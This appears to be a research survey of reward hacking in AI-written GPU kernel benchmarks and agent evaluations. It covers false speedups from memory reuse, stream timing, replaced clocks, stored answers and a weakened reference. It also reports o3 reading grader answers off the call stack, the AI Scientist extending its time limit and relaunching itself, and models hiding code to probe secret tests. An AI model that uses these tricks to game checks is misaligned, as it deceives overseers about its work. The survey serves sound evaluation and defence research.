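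In training, this fault would have rewarded a model far more for an empty program than for a real speedup. Kevin's score for a correct program is 0.3 plus its measured speedup, with no upper limit. A program that does the computation 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch scores 1.8, while an empty program that passed as correct on the original square matrix multiplication would score about 70.

Repairing the memory fault did not end the reward hacking. In early experiments with a small model, Baronio and colleagues found that it copied the PyTorch reference, or wrapped a broken CUDA program in code that fell back on PyTorch when the program failed. They attribute this to the tasks being too hard for the model. Their training method samples 16 programs for a task and rewards each by how many standard deviations its score is above the group's average. If one copied program scores and the other 15 get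 nothing, the copy is almost four standard deviations above the average. If eight honest programs earn the same score as the copy, it is less than one standard deviation above. A hack is therefore reinforced most strongly on tasks the model cannot do, which fits the argument about hard tasks.

A more capable model helped, but it also left the computationally intensive operations to PyTorch and rewrote only the simple ones. The developers then gave a score of zero to any program that used PyTorch's own operators.

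The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's notes on KernelBench v0.1 list four common patterns of reward hacking. Models call a ready-made library instead of writing CUDA code, write the code but never call it, produce programs that do nothing and benefit from reused memory, or mislead the timer. Later benchmarks document the timer exploits in more detail. The lab doesn't say how often each pattern occurs, but it reports that new exploits appear after it patches known ones.

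### Sakana's revised results

In September 2025, Sakana AI published its revision as a new paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025), with a new benchmark, robust-kbench. The page for the original announcement now carries only the new paper's abstract. Lange, Sun and colleagues ran an updated version of the search, with newer models, on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

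Their filters follow METR's. One removes tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. METR gives KernelBench's tolerance as 0.01, so a program that returned only zeros would pass such a task. Others remove tasks whose outputs barely change with the input. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, identified tasks with needlessly slow reference implementations. Together the filters flagged almost 90 of the 200 tasks, most of them only for the slow reference.

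The paper prints the code of two programs from the contaminated tasks, and neither depends on leftover memory. The first multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, so the task amounts to multiplying each row by a single number. The reference code does a full matrix multiplication, which takes *n* times as many multiplications for an *n* × *n* diagonal matrix. The new program is correct and ran 51 times as fast, but any competent programmer could have got most of that gain by rewriting the PyTorch line. The 57-fold speedup in the February announcement was for the same operation and may well have been real but unimpressive too.

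The second program ran 124 times as fast as its reference. The task ends by averaging a set of numbers into one, then applying a softmax, a fixed function and a scaling factor. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the earlier steps don't affect the output. The program writes the resulting constant to every position. Its source still contains loops for the earlier steps, but the program never uses their result, so the compiler can delete them. The output is correct for every input, so this is a specification gap rather than an exploit. This result would contribute about 0.6 to an ordinary average of speedups over 200 tasks.

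The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore comes mostly from correcting for bad tasks. It can't be used to work out how many of the February speedups came from the memory fault, because the models and the harness had changed and a slow reference is a different problem from a faulty check. The fall is consistent with Ha's estimate of the real gains.

Robust-kbench tests each program with several input settings and starting states and measures its running time in more than one way. During the search, language models also check each candidate's source code before it runs. They can detect that a program never writes its output, regardless of what is in memory. But these checks are far from reliable, as the three specialized checkers judged only 73 to 82 per cent of programs correctly on sets in which about half were faulty. On the new tasks, Lange and colleagues report speedups of up to 2.5 times,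 but some of these programs were no longer faster on input sizes not used in the search.

### Whether the search found the fault

Sakana said in its statement that the system "found" the exploit and a way to "cheat". Import AI likened this to a student marking their own homework. That comparison overstates the program's role, since the harness did the marking and credited the reference's output to the candidate.

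An accident followed by selection would be enough to produce the false speedups, without anyone aiming for them at any stage. In Sakana's archive for the two easier levels of KernelBench, some 3,500 of about 25,000 programs (14 per cent) ran but failed the accuracy check. Some faulty programs leave part of their output unwritten because they launch too few threads or get an index wrong. If such a program also allocates its output with `torch::empty`, as many correct ones do, it can pass, and it looks faster because it computes less. The search can then build on it in later rounds.

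To exploit this deliberately, a model would have had to know or guess that the harness ran the reference first and released its memory. Lange and colleagues describe feedback made up of error summaries, running times and profiling data, which would not reveal this directly. A model might have inferred it from general knowledge of PyTorch, but no published reasoning shows one doing so.

The softmax program, by contrast, includes a comment that a softmax of a single value is always 1.0, so the model had evidently noticed the shortcut and taken it. Doing so required knowledge of the task, which was in the prompt, but no knowledge of the harness. The case shows that these models could spot a flaw visible to them, but it doesn't support the same inference about flaws they could not see.

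The history of the February programs could help settle whether the false speedups were deliberate or a result of selection. Intent would be more likely if unrelated programs on many tasks all omitted the same work and had comments about reusing memory. On the present evidence, selection is the better explanation because it accounts for more with fewer assumptions.

Scrapbox also preserves a defence of Sakana by the user @kyo_takano, who argued that an earlier result had slipped through by accident and that such a defect could be detected only afterwards. It probably was an accident, but the second claim is too generous. METR had caught a similar result by asking why it was so fast, and Sakana's report cites METR's study.

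Exploits that enter an archive can become training data. Sakana released 17,481 programs as verified and suggested using them to train other models. If, for illustration, 1% were exploits, the collection would contain about 175 programs that pass verification without doing the work, and anyone who favoured the fastest programs would pick those first.

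## False speedups in later GPU kernel benchmarks

After Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, developers of GPU benchmarks expected some of their best results to be false and built checks to catch them. The checks also let them count exploits, which Sakana had not done publicly. The first large count came from a project whose timings were wrong despite the unusual care it had taken over them.

### Work on a stream the timer ignores

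Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model on KernelBench's 250 tasks, with measured speedup as the reward. Each prompt also contained two earlier programs with their scores, and faster programs were more likely to be selected. A false speedup could therefore spread through both training and later prompts.

Each candidate had a GPU to itself for 30 minutes. The harness ran the reference and the candidate in random order, discarded measurements that varied too much, and remeasured any speedup above 3× on a second GPU. Li and colleagues also tested correctness on 1,000 random inputs, instead of the five used in earlier work. The first version of their paper reported an average speedup of 17.7×, a maximum of 449×, and averages of 13.9× to 19.0× on five other types of GPU.

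These precautions guard against random noise, but the fault was systematic. KernelBench's timer measured the time between two markers in the GPU's main stream, so it missed work on any other stream. If a program takes 0.02 milliseconds to hand a 2-millisecond computation to another stream, the GPU reaches the second marker after 0.02 milliseconds, and the program appears 100 times as fast as a 2-millisecond reference. Repeating the measurement on another GPU gives the same false result.

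In a later version, Li and colleagues reported that 82 of the 250 GPU kernels (32.8 per cent) had exploited the timer in this way, for an apparent overall speedup of about 18×. After they changed the timer to wait for every stream, the corrected average was 3.12×. The median fell much less, from 1.81× to 1.42×, because a minority of very large speedups had dominated the average. The revision also fixed other faults, so the stream exploit may not explain the whole fall.

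The 32.8 per cent is a share of final results, one for each task. It does not measure how common the exploit was among all the programs the model wrote, or whether it became more common during training. It also does not establish that the model intended to exploit the timer. Programmers often use extra streams to run independent pieces of work side by side, so the model may have started with ordinary parallel code and received far too much reward because the timer overstated its speed.

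As in Sakana's case, outsiders helped expose the problem. On the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1*, one tester reported trying five random tasks and finding speedups below 1.5× after correcting the benchmark. The tester objected to the streams and also to some candidates' use of PyTorch features that were not switched on in the baseline. That makes the comparison unfair, but it is not an exploit, since anyone could get the same gain by changing a setting. The developers replied that they had fixed the timing and added stronger baselines.

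### Replaced clocks and stored answers

A candidate can also fake a speedup by tampering with the harness's timer. In Python, a program can replace a function in any library loaded in the same process, including the function that reports elapsed time. If a candidate substitutes one that returns a tenth of the true time, it appears ten times as fast even though its computation is unchanged. While building SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues saw agents do this. Their harness now compares the memory addresses of critical functions before and after each candidate runs.

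*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an earlier line of defence, which inspects the source code and rejects any candidate that patches timing functions. The same harness keeps the reference's output in memory until the comparison is over, so a candidate cannot reuse it. However, some submissions to SOL-ExecBench contained compiled machine code disguised as text and loaded it at run time, so a reviewer had no readable source for the part that mattered.

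A program can produce a false speedup by storing its answer. Harnesses time dozens of runs, each of which is supposed to repeat the computation, but the program can compute the answer once, during the correctness test, and return the stored copy in the timed runs. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that in early agent runs, agents that could see the whole project's code used this trick to get speedups above 1,000×. In response, the developers added rules against it to every agent's first prompt.

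A harness can make it harder for a program to reuse stored answers, though each measure leaves a way around it. A program can store its answer under the input's memory address and return it when that address appears again. Copying the input to a new address before each run may not stop this, because PyTorch reuses memory and the copy can land on an old address. Lin and colleagues therefore shift the address by 256 bytes on every run. A program could still recognize an input by its contents, so they rely on a language model to read the code and catch this.

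A candidate can also postpone its work until the clock has stopped. It returns an object that resembles an array of numbers but calculates them only when the harness compares it with the reference. Outside users found this in CUDA-L1's programs, and Lin and colleagues saw it too. SOL-ExecBench now accepts only ordinary PyTorch arrays. *CANN Bench* lists the same trick, along with stored outputs and altered timers, among the exploits it defends against on Ascend processors, so these weaknesses are not limited to Nvidia's software.

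GPU MODE (2026), a community that runs GPU programming competitions, analysed a subtler entry written by an agent. The harness timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15. The entry did the work of all 15 calls in a single launch. In one test case, a separate call took 18.75 microseconds and the combined launch took 72.51, which the harness reported as 4.83 per call, an apparent speedup of 3.88×. The program did all the arithmetic but went through the fixed startup time of roughly 20 microseconds once instead of 15 times, so it would be no faster for someone who needs one result at a time.

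The entry also switched to a legitimate method for the largest inputs, where combining the calls would barely have helped. The trick is unlikely to have been an accident, since the code included a rule for when to use it.

### Why lower precision is disputed

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, and GPUs calculate faster with fewer digits. One third is stored as about 0.33333334 in the 32-bit format FP32 and about 0.33325 in the 16-bit format FP16. A program can convert 32-bit inputs to FP16, calculate faster, and convert the result back. The error in this example is less than 0.0001, so a harness with a tolerance of 0.001 would accept it.

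A program that computes at lower precision than its inputs breaks the assumption that a candidate will keep that precision throughout. Whether this is cheating depends on what the task required, and a PyTorch reference does not specify how exact the intermediate steps must be. Engineers routinely lower precision to speed up neural networks, which often work just as well that way. Lin and colleagues count lowered precision as reward hacking but allow it when the input and output formats match and the results meet a tight tolerance. In many of these cases the fault is a gap in the specification, since the harness measured the running time correctly and the output was as accurate as the test required.

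*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with a similar shortcut, Nvidia's TF32 mode, by turning it on for the PyTorch baseline instead of penalizing candidates that used it. TF32 speeds up the multiplication of 32-bit matrices by rounding the inputs to about as many digits as FP16 keeps. Users can turn it on in PyTorch with one line of code, but KernelBench had left it off in the baseline. A candidate that used it could therefore look much faster than PyTorch merely by doing what practitioners already do.

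### What SOL-ExecBench counted

SOL-ExecBench has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models that process language, images, audio and video. Lin and colleagues ran agents on all of them, using Nvidia B200 GPUs, to produce fast programs for later entrants to beat. Several agents worked independently on each task under a fixed budget of time and money. After each round, the next group of agents could build on any of the valid solutions. A remote sandbox ran the programs and checked them as they ran, and a language model examined the source of every submission for cheating.

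The checks flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent. That implies about 4,060 submissions in all, or 17 per task.

| What the submission did | Assumption it broke | Flagged | Share of submissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculated in lower precision | The program keeps the precision of its inputs | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | The clock belongs to the harness | 134 | 3.3% |
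| Hid work on another stream | All work passes through the timed stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returned stored outputs | Every timed run repeats the computation | 67 | 1.6% |
| Used other methods, such as background threads | Various | 29 | 0.7% |

Without the disputed category, 330 submissions remain, or about 8 per cent. Both figures omit any exploits the detectors missed and include any legitimate programs the model judge wrongly flagged. Lin and colleagues give no error rate for their judge, and similar checkers in Sakana's revised system often made mistakes.

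Some of the flagged programs may have been accidental. Lin and colleagues describe one that used a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU work that a program can replay with little overhead. PyTorch makes the recording on a separate stream, and the candidate's code did not pass that stream to the library doing the calculation. The library did the work once, outside the recording, and produced a correct output, so the replays contained no work and finished almost instantly. They present this as a sophisticated exploit, but a programmer who forgot to pass on the stream would have written the same code.

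Their scoring also limits how much an exploit can gain. For each task they estimate *T*ₛ, the shortest time the hardware would allow, and choose a baseline time *T*ᵦ. A correct program that takes time *T* scores

(*T*ᵦ − *T*ₛ) / ((*T* − *T*ₛ) + (*T*ᵦ − *T*ₛ)).

A program scores 0.5 for matching the baseline and 1 for reaching the hardware limit. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a legitimate program that takes 75 scores 0.67. An exploit that reports 51 microseconds scores 0.98, and one that reports less than 50 triggers an audit. Under the usual speedup ratio, an exploit that reported a tenth of a microsecond would score 1,000 and could dominate the benchmark's average. The bounded score prevents that, but the 51-microsecond exploit still outranks the legitimate program.

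### How much speedup KernelBench-Verified left

Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, asked seven leading models to write GPU kernels for the KernelBench tasks. Each model had five attempts at each task, with no feedback between them, and the fastest correct attempt counted. The researchers made two corrections. They turned on TF32 for the baseline, and they also tested each program on the original inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

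The original inputs for many tasks were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the prompt contained the code that generated them. One task was ReLU, which changes only negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions used in the test, and otherwise ran a proper GPU kernel. The reported speedup was 374×. Changing the signs of the inputs exposed the shortcut, but changing only their dimensions would not have. Since the model was evidently able to write a proper kernel, this is one of the clearer cases of a program tailored to its test.

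GPT-5.5 had the best results. Its programs averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the original rules and 0.88 times under the corrected ones. Even under the corrected rules, they still beat PyTorch on 53 per cent of tasks. The averages are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very large ratios than ordinary averages are.

Most of the drop in measured speedup came from the fairer baseline, not from new inputs exposing exploits. On tasks that chain several operations, the baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the new inputs lowered it only to 0.85×. On single operations, where shortcuts such as the ReLU one are easiest, the new inputs cut the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the baseline lowered it to 0.90×.

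At least one model's program failed on the new inputs in 35 of the 250 tasks, but some of these programs were not exploits and failed because they used formulas that lose accuracy when numbers grow or shrink. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the GPU's fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup on the chained tasks. The models could therefore produce real speedups, which the original benchmark had mixed with false ones.

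### The programs that survived

Zhang and colleagues next examined 453 programs that had passed both corrections and still beat PyTorch. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judged each program separately, and both flagged the same six. The researchers reviewed these by hand and cleared two that had only fixed the length of a loop to match the input size, which is a standard optimization. The other four, 0.9 per cent of the programs examined, remained flagged.

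The four are much milder than a replaced clock:

- Kimi K2.6 paired predictions with the wrong labels in a task that averages a penalty over about a billion of them. With random data the average hardly changes, so the program passed, at 8.3×. This looks like an indexing mistake, and reading the right label would probably have cost little time.
- GPT-5.5 multiplied a long row of numbers together and stopped once the running product reached exactly zero, for a speedup of 4.3×. That is correct unless an infinite or undefined value comes later in the row. The speedup is genuine on the test data, where the product reaches zero within about 150 of 32,768 numbers, but would vanish on data whose product stays above zero.
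- Gemini 3 Flash replaced the last step of a calculation with a constant that is right except in unusual cases, and gained 1.1×.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 started a recurrent network from zeros instead of random numbers, which hardly affects the output after 512 steps. It gained 1.02×.

The paper calls all four "genuine hacks", which seems too harsh because only the first gives a wrong answer on ordinary data. But the count may be too low, because it excludes eight programs that only Claude flagged. Their algebra was wrong, but their errors stayed within the tolerance. Including them would bring the total to 12, or 2.6 per cent.

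These figures are compatible with SOL-ExecBench's 14.5 per cent, and a single search could produce both. Lin and colleagues reported rejected submissions as a share of all submissions, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported the remaining suspicious programs as a share of the winners that had already passed their tests. If agents made 1,000 submissions, of which 145 were exploits, and the checks rejected 140 of those and accepted everything else, exploits would make up 14.5 per cent of submissions but only 5 of the 860 accepted ones, or 0.6 per cent.

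The searches also differed. Lin and colleagues' agents submitted repeatedly and could build on one another's work, while Zhang and colleagues' models got no feedback. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden tests it had failed could adjust its program to pass them without fixing the underlying error.

### Whether repairs removed exploits or moved them

The best before-and-after figures for a repair come from live competitions. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes a system they added to three contests for AMD hardware. It combines fixed rules, a check against hardware limits and a language model that looks for new exploits. The developers then write further rules to catch the exploits it finds. The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45 per cent (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37 per cent (152 of 40,998).

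A ninefold fall suggests that the defences worked, at least against the exploits they could recognize. The measured rate could have fallen because entrants gave up cheating or because they switched to methods that the system missed. One agent can also add hundreds of submissions to the total by repeating the same exploit, so the total does not show how many separate cheats there were.

Exploits changed form in other projects too. Early in CUDA-L1's training, the model shrank the tasks by reducing settings such as the batch size, and stored answers under the input's address. Li and colleagues banned both in the prompt, but a third of the final programs turned out to exploit the timer. They later added a separate model to check suspicious rewards. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that the exploits that emerged on KernelBench after a patch were often harder to detect than the old ones.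 *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collected 15 publicly reported ways to cheat KernelBench, 11 of which attack the timing or correctness tests. Some of that variety must come from closer scrutiny as well as new behaviour.

Even when a harness's timing is hard to manipulate, a model can still avoid writing the GPU kernel. Tehrani and colleagues saw programs that called PyTorch's own version of the operation and then passed the result through a GPU kernel that only copied it. Others launched a GPU kernel and ignored its output. The answers and timings were both correct, so neither test could detect the problem. *KernelAudit* (2026) therefore argues that checking outputs cannot show whether a program followed the rules.

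*KernelGenBench* (2026) tests for such decoys by running each program twice, the second time with its GPU kernel disabled. If the output stays the same, the kernel was not contributing to it. This test and a scan of the source code together caught 13 submissions when each model had one attempt at a task, and 30 when each had five.

The repairs also differ in how many exploits they block. Making the timer wait for every stream removes the reward for hiding work there by any method, while a list of forbidden functions blocks only the methods someone has thought of. Some of the strongest repairs also forbid honest techniques. For example, SOL-ExecBench bans extra streams, which are a legitimate way to run work in parallel. Hardened harnesses have not replaced human review either. Lin and colleagues inspect every program by hand before adopting it as a baseline, and *CompoundingKernel* (2026)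 lists a later system, Recursive, whose developers tackled the same 235 tasks with a repeatedly updated exploit detector and both human and AI review.

*RealisticTritonBench* avoids much of this by running the candidate inside a complete AI model and timing the model's responses. The model's next step uses the candidate's output immediately, so hidden work either delays the response or corrupts it. A stored answer also soon becomes wrong, because the inputs change over thousands of calls. The same test could help settle the dispute over precision, since it measures whether the whole model remains accurate when one part uses fewer digits.

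## Agents that change their time limits, clocks and graders

A program submitted to a GPU benchmark can interfere with the harness only while it runs. An *agent*, a model that runs commands and edits files over many steps, has more opportunities to interfere because the files that limit or score its work may be on the machine it uses. Sakana AI published the best-known early example in August 2024, six months before it announced the AI CUDA Engineer.

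### The AI Scientist's time limit

Sakana's AI Scientist, built with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia, automated machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. For each idea, a coding assistant repeatedly edited a file called `experiment.py`, which started as a human-written template. The harness ran the file after each edit and, if the run failed or took too long, sent the error back to the assistant to fix.

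In a passage on safe code execution, *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when experiments exceeded the time limit, the system it presents in some cases "attempted to edit the code to extend the time limit arbitrarily" instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, the system wrote code that "initiated a system call to relaunch itself". Each copy started another, and someone had to stop them. A third run saved a snapshot after every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

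*Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a blog post written in response, interpreted these incidents as an agent acquiring more computing time, copies of itself and storage. It presented them as a harmless early case of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources and remove limits because doing so helps with almost any goal.

The most detailed objection came from nostalgebraist, a commenter on the post, who compared Sakana's published screenshots with its released code. The screenshots show edits to `experiment.py`, the file the system was supposed to edit. The released code enforces the time limit in a separate file, `perform_experiments.py`, which the system apparently could not change. The edited lines don't resemble the code in that file, but they use a variable from the released experiment templates, which suggests that an earlier template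 had its own time limit next to the training code. If so, the AI Scientist changed a setting in its experiment, not the harness. The released prompts and code comments also don't mention a time limit or forbid changing one.

Nostalgebraist thought the relaunch came from a confusing prompt. According to the prompt, after each change "we will run the command" for the next experiment. A line in capitals required the proposed change to use this command format. A model could easily conclude that its code had to contain the command. The model's message in the screenshot fits that reading, since it describes the new line as starting the next experiment when the current one ends. Nostalgebraist called the terabyte of snapshots plain bad programming.

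Another commenter compared the model to a junior engineer who raises a timeout to make a failing test pass, without understanding what the test is for. The commenter added that the reason may not matter much, because the limit fails either way.

The objection has one weak point, as nostalgebraist acknowledged. The screenshots seem to come from a version of the code that Sakana did not release, and that version could have contained a warning about the limit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes whose authors include Jeff Clune of the original team, gives a newer account but doesn't settle the question. It says the model changed the limit from two hours to four and still calls the edited files the system's "own execution scripts", but its caption places the relaunch command in the experiment script, as nostalgebraist did. It also describes a "controlled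 sandbox", whereas the 2024 paper reported "minimal direct sandboxing". The 2024 description of the sandboxing is more credible because the developers were admitting something against their own interest.

The researchers wanted a two-hour limit, and the model tried to remove it after a run timed out. This is a good reason to keep limits out of files an agent can edit, but it is weak evidence that the model was evading control. The harness had reported the timeout as an error to fix and, as far as anyone can tell, no rule forbade this fix. The edit would not have produced a false result either, since an experiment that runs for four hours is still a real experiment. The paper doesn't say how many runs involved such edits.

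### What o3 did on METR's tasks

A better test of whether agents knowingly cheat is one where the agent has read a rule and has no reason to touch the grader. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published by Von Arx, Chan and Barnes at METR in June 2025, reports many such cases. It covers runs on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, and HCAST, a larger and more varied collection of software tasks.

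In one RE-Bench task, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week replication of part of the study, the score is the logarithm of the script's running time in seconds, so lower is better. The grader also compares the trained weights with those the original script produced and accepts them if the absolute differences add up to less than 5.3.

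An agent can pass by copying the reference weights instead of training, which makes the difference from the reference exactly zero and lets the script finish almost at once. If the original script takes 300 seconds, honestly doubling its speed lowers the score from 5.7 to 5.0, while a copy that takes 5 seconds lowers it to 1.6. METR found that OpenAI's o3 exploited this task in nearly every run.

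In another task, the agent must write a fast GPU kernel. The grader computes the correct answer before it calls the agent's function. Python's *call stack* records every function that has started but not finished, along with its variables. One of o3's programs searched the call stack for the grader's answer and returned it. The program also disabled the command that makes the harness wait for the GPU to finish before it reads the clock, so the measured time would have been too short whatever the program computed.

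Alex Novikov, who helped develop Google DeepMind's early FunSearch system, told Dharna and colleagues that the search had found where the harness kept the correct output in memory and changed that output to make it easier to match.

Searching the call stack is much harder to explain as an accident than the memory fault behind Sakana's false speedups, because finding one of the grader's variables takes several lines of code that have no other use in a GPU kernel.

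### Why the rates differed so much

METR detected reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 runs on RE-Bench, or 30.4 per cent. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* cites this figure as evidence that hand-written checkers are fragile. On HCAST, METR detected it in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7 per cent. The pooled rate is 3.9 per cent, but it depends mainly on how many runs METR did on each benchmark.

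The fine-tuning task must account for much of the RE-Bench figure. If METR had divided its runs evenly among the seven tasks, about 18 would have been on that one. If o3 had exploited all 18, the rate on the other six tasks would be about 19 per cent. That is still about 26 times the HCAST rate, so one task can't explain the whole gap.

METR thought agents cheated more on RE-Bench than on HCAST mainly because they could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which they usually could not do on HCAST. This is plausible, because an agent that can read the grader doesn't have to guess where the grader's faults are. But the two task sets also differ in difficulty, and many RE-Bench tasks have no maximum score, so a false result can always beat an honest one. METR did not vary these factors separately.

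Differences in detection could also explain some of the gap. METR detected exploits partly by looking for impossibly high scores. This works well on tasks that measure speed, but on a task with a fixed maximum score, an exploit can score the same as an honest solution. METR also used language models to read the transcripts, but it lacked reliable examples for testing such monitors. To provide them, it released *MALT* (2025), a collection of transcripts that people had reviewed and labelled, four months after the study.

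### Whether the models knew

After o3 had cheated, METR asked it whether its behaviour matched what the task's designers intended, and it answered no ten times out of ten. The junior-engineer explanation fits o3 less well than it fits the AI Scientist, because o3 could recognise, when asked, that its behaviour was unintended. But the question itself may have prompted that answer, and the result doesn't show that o3 considered the designers' intentions while it was working.

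Later models were less candid about cheating in cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating in these tests attempted it, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time.

The one-week reproduction gives better evidence about o3 because it tested how the model responded to different instructions. It used only the fine-tuning task, with a language model as judge. With the original prompt, all ten runs were hacks. Adding a sentence that told o3 to train its own model and not just copy the reference model made no difference, and neither did completely rewriting the prompt to list copying among the forbidden methods. Adding a warning that any attempt at cheating would lead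 to disqualification cut the hacks to three runs in ten. In the other seven, o3 tried real improvements, such as switching off a setting that saves memory but reduces speed.

If the warning had no effect, a difference as large as ten against three would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the warning was one of several prompts tried on a single task and the judge was checked only briefly, on a few examples. Still, the warning did not mention copying or explain the task any better. For it to work, o3 must already have treated copying the weights as something that could count as cheating, so misunderstanding the task can't be the whole explanation.

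A last version presented the job as a casual request from a colleague who was going to lunch, and o3 went back to cheating. The project's author suspected the model had recognized that the story was made up. o3 may instead have cheated because the request sounded friendly and mentioned no penalty.

### METR's results in 2026

A year after the o3 study, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same agent setup. METR counted both exploits of the environment and strategies that the task disallowed as cheating. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

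These examples weaken the idea that agents cheat mainly when the grader is visible. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for graders that METR had hidden. METR did not publish the model's cheating rate with its summary, so readers cannot compare it with o3's 30.4 per cent. METR cautioned that prompt and task wording also affects how often models cheat.

The cheating made it almost impossible to say how capable the model was. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate depended on how it treated the cheating:

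| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The first row uses METR's standard method, which may be too harsh because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

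Cheating also seems to be concentrated on hard problems. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's Frontier Risk Report, from earlier in 2026, as finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". This fits the argument from optimization pressure, which predicts more cheating when honest solutions become rare. But harder tasks are also usually longer, which gives an agent more time to find a fault.

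METR regarded GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch misbehaviour. If later models appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

### Attacking and repairing graders automatically

METR found exploits by examining what agents had already done. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Fewshot, describes a way to look for exploits in advance. The researchers first told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. The models could not read the checkers.

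The researchers found 323 tasks (16 per cent) that at least one model could exploit. The models were told to cheat and the figure counts tasks, so it measures how many checkers have a fault that these models can find. It does not show how often a model would exploit those faults on an ordinary run. A language model separated the exploits from honest solutions, and the researchers found no mistakes when they inspected the first 49 tasks by hand.

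Many tasks had several faults. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and the checker ran the `xrandr` program to confirm them. Some agents replaced `xrandr` with a short script that printed the three expected lines. Others installed empty packages with the right names, or started a dummy process that looked like the display server. Verifying that `xrandr` was genuine would block only the first method.

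The researchers therefore automated the repairs too, with three agents:

1. The *hacker* gets up to three attempts to pass the checker without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, the *fixer* reads the exploit and rewrites the checker to reject it.
3. The *solver* then attempts the task honestly. If the new checker rejects its work, the researchers' program undoes the repair.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the rounds run out. Tasks with a common harness can share repairs. The researchers also let the hacker read the checker, which the agents in their final tests could not do.

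Reading the checker led one hacker to slow down the reference program, which raises the measured speedup just as a faster candidate does. The hacker found the reference through Python's list of objects in memory and added useless matrix multiplications to it. The harness reported a speedup of 93,862×. A model without access to the checker did not find this method in 49 attempts.

The researchers ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks and on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a popular benchmark for command-line agents. Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer. Stronger models then carried out the attacks in the final tests, some with and some without hints about publicly known exploits.

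| Test | Accepted before repair | Accepted after repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KernelBench, known exploits (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks without hints (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks without hints (Claude Opus 4.7) | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% | 39% |
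| Terminal Bench, attacks without hints (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 65% |

The zeros for KernelBench are impressive because a weaker model built defences that stopped stronger ones, but they don't show that the defences stop every attack. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12×, so a false speedup of 5× would not appear in the table. They also generated the attacks once and rescored the same programs after each round, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the repairs. Even with no successes in 49 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

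There is also direct evidence that faults remained, because in the full KernelBench run the hacker was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped it after 14 rounds. The loop can also end early while faults remain. In one simpler version, where the hacker could not read the checker and tasks did not share repairs, the loop ended after two rounds because the hacker could find no more exploits. Claude Opus 4.7's attacks without hints still succeeded 61 per cent of the time, as often as before.

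The checker reached the 98 per cent acceptance rate for honest solutions only after a further repair. To save money, the researchers had replaced the KernelBench solver with a fixed reference solution. One of the new defences stopped candidates from searching the call stack, as o3 had done, by disabling a part of Python that PyTorch needs to load custom CUDA code. The reference solution contained no such code, so it kept passing while the final checker rejected every honest program from both models. The researchers then showed the fixer the honest programs it had blocked and asked it to relax the defences. The acceptance rate for honest programs recovered, and the attacks still failed.

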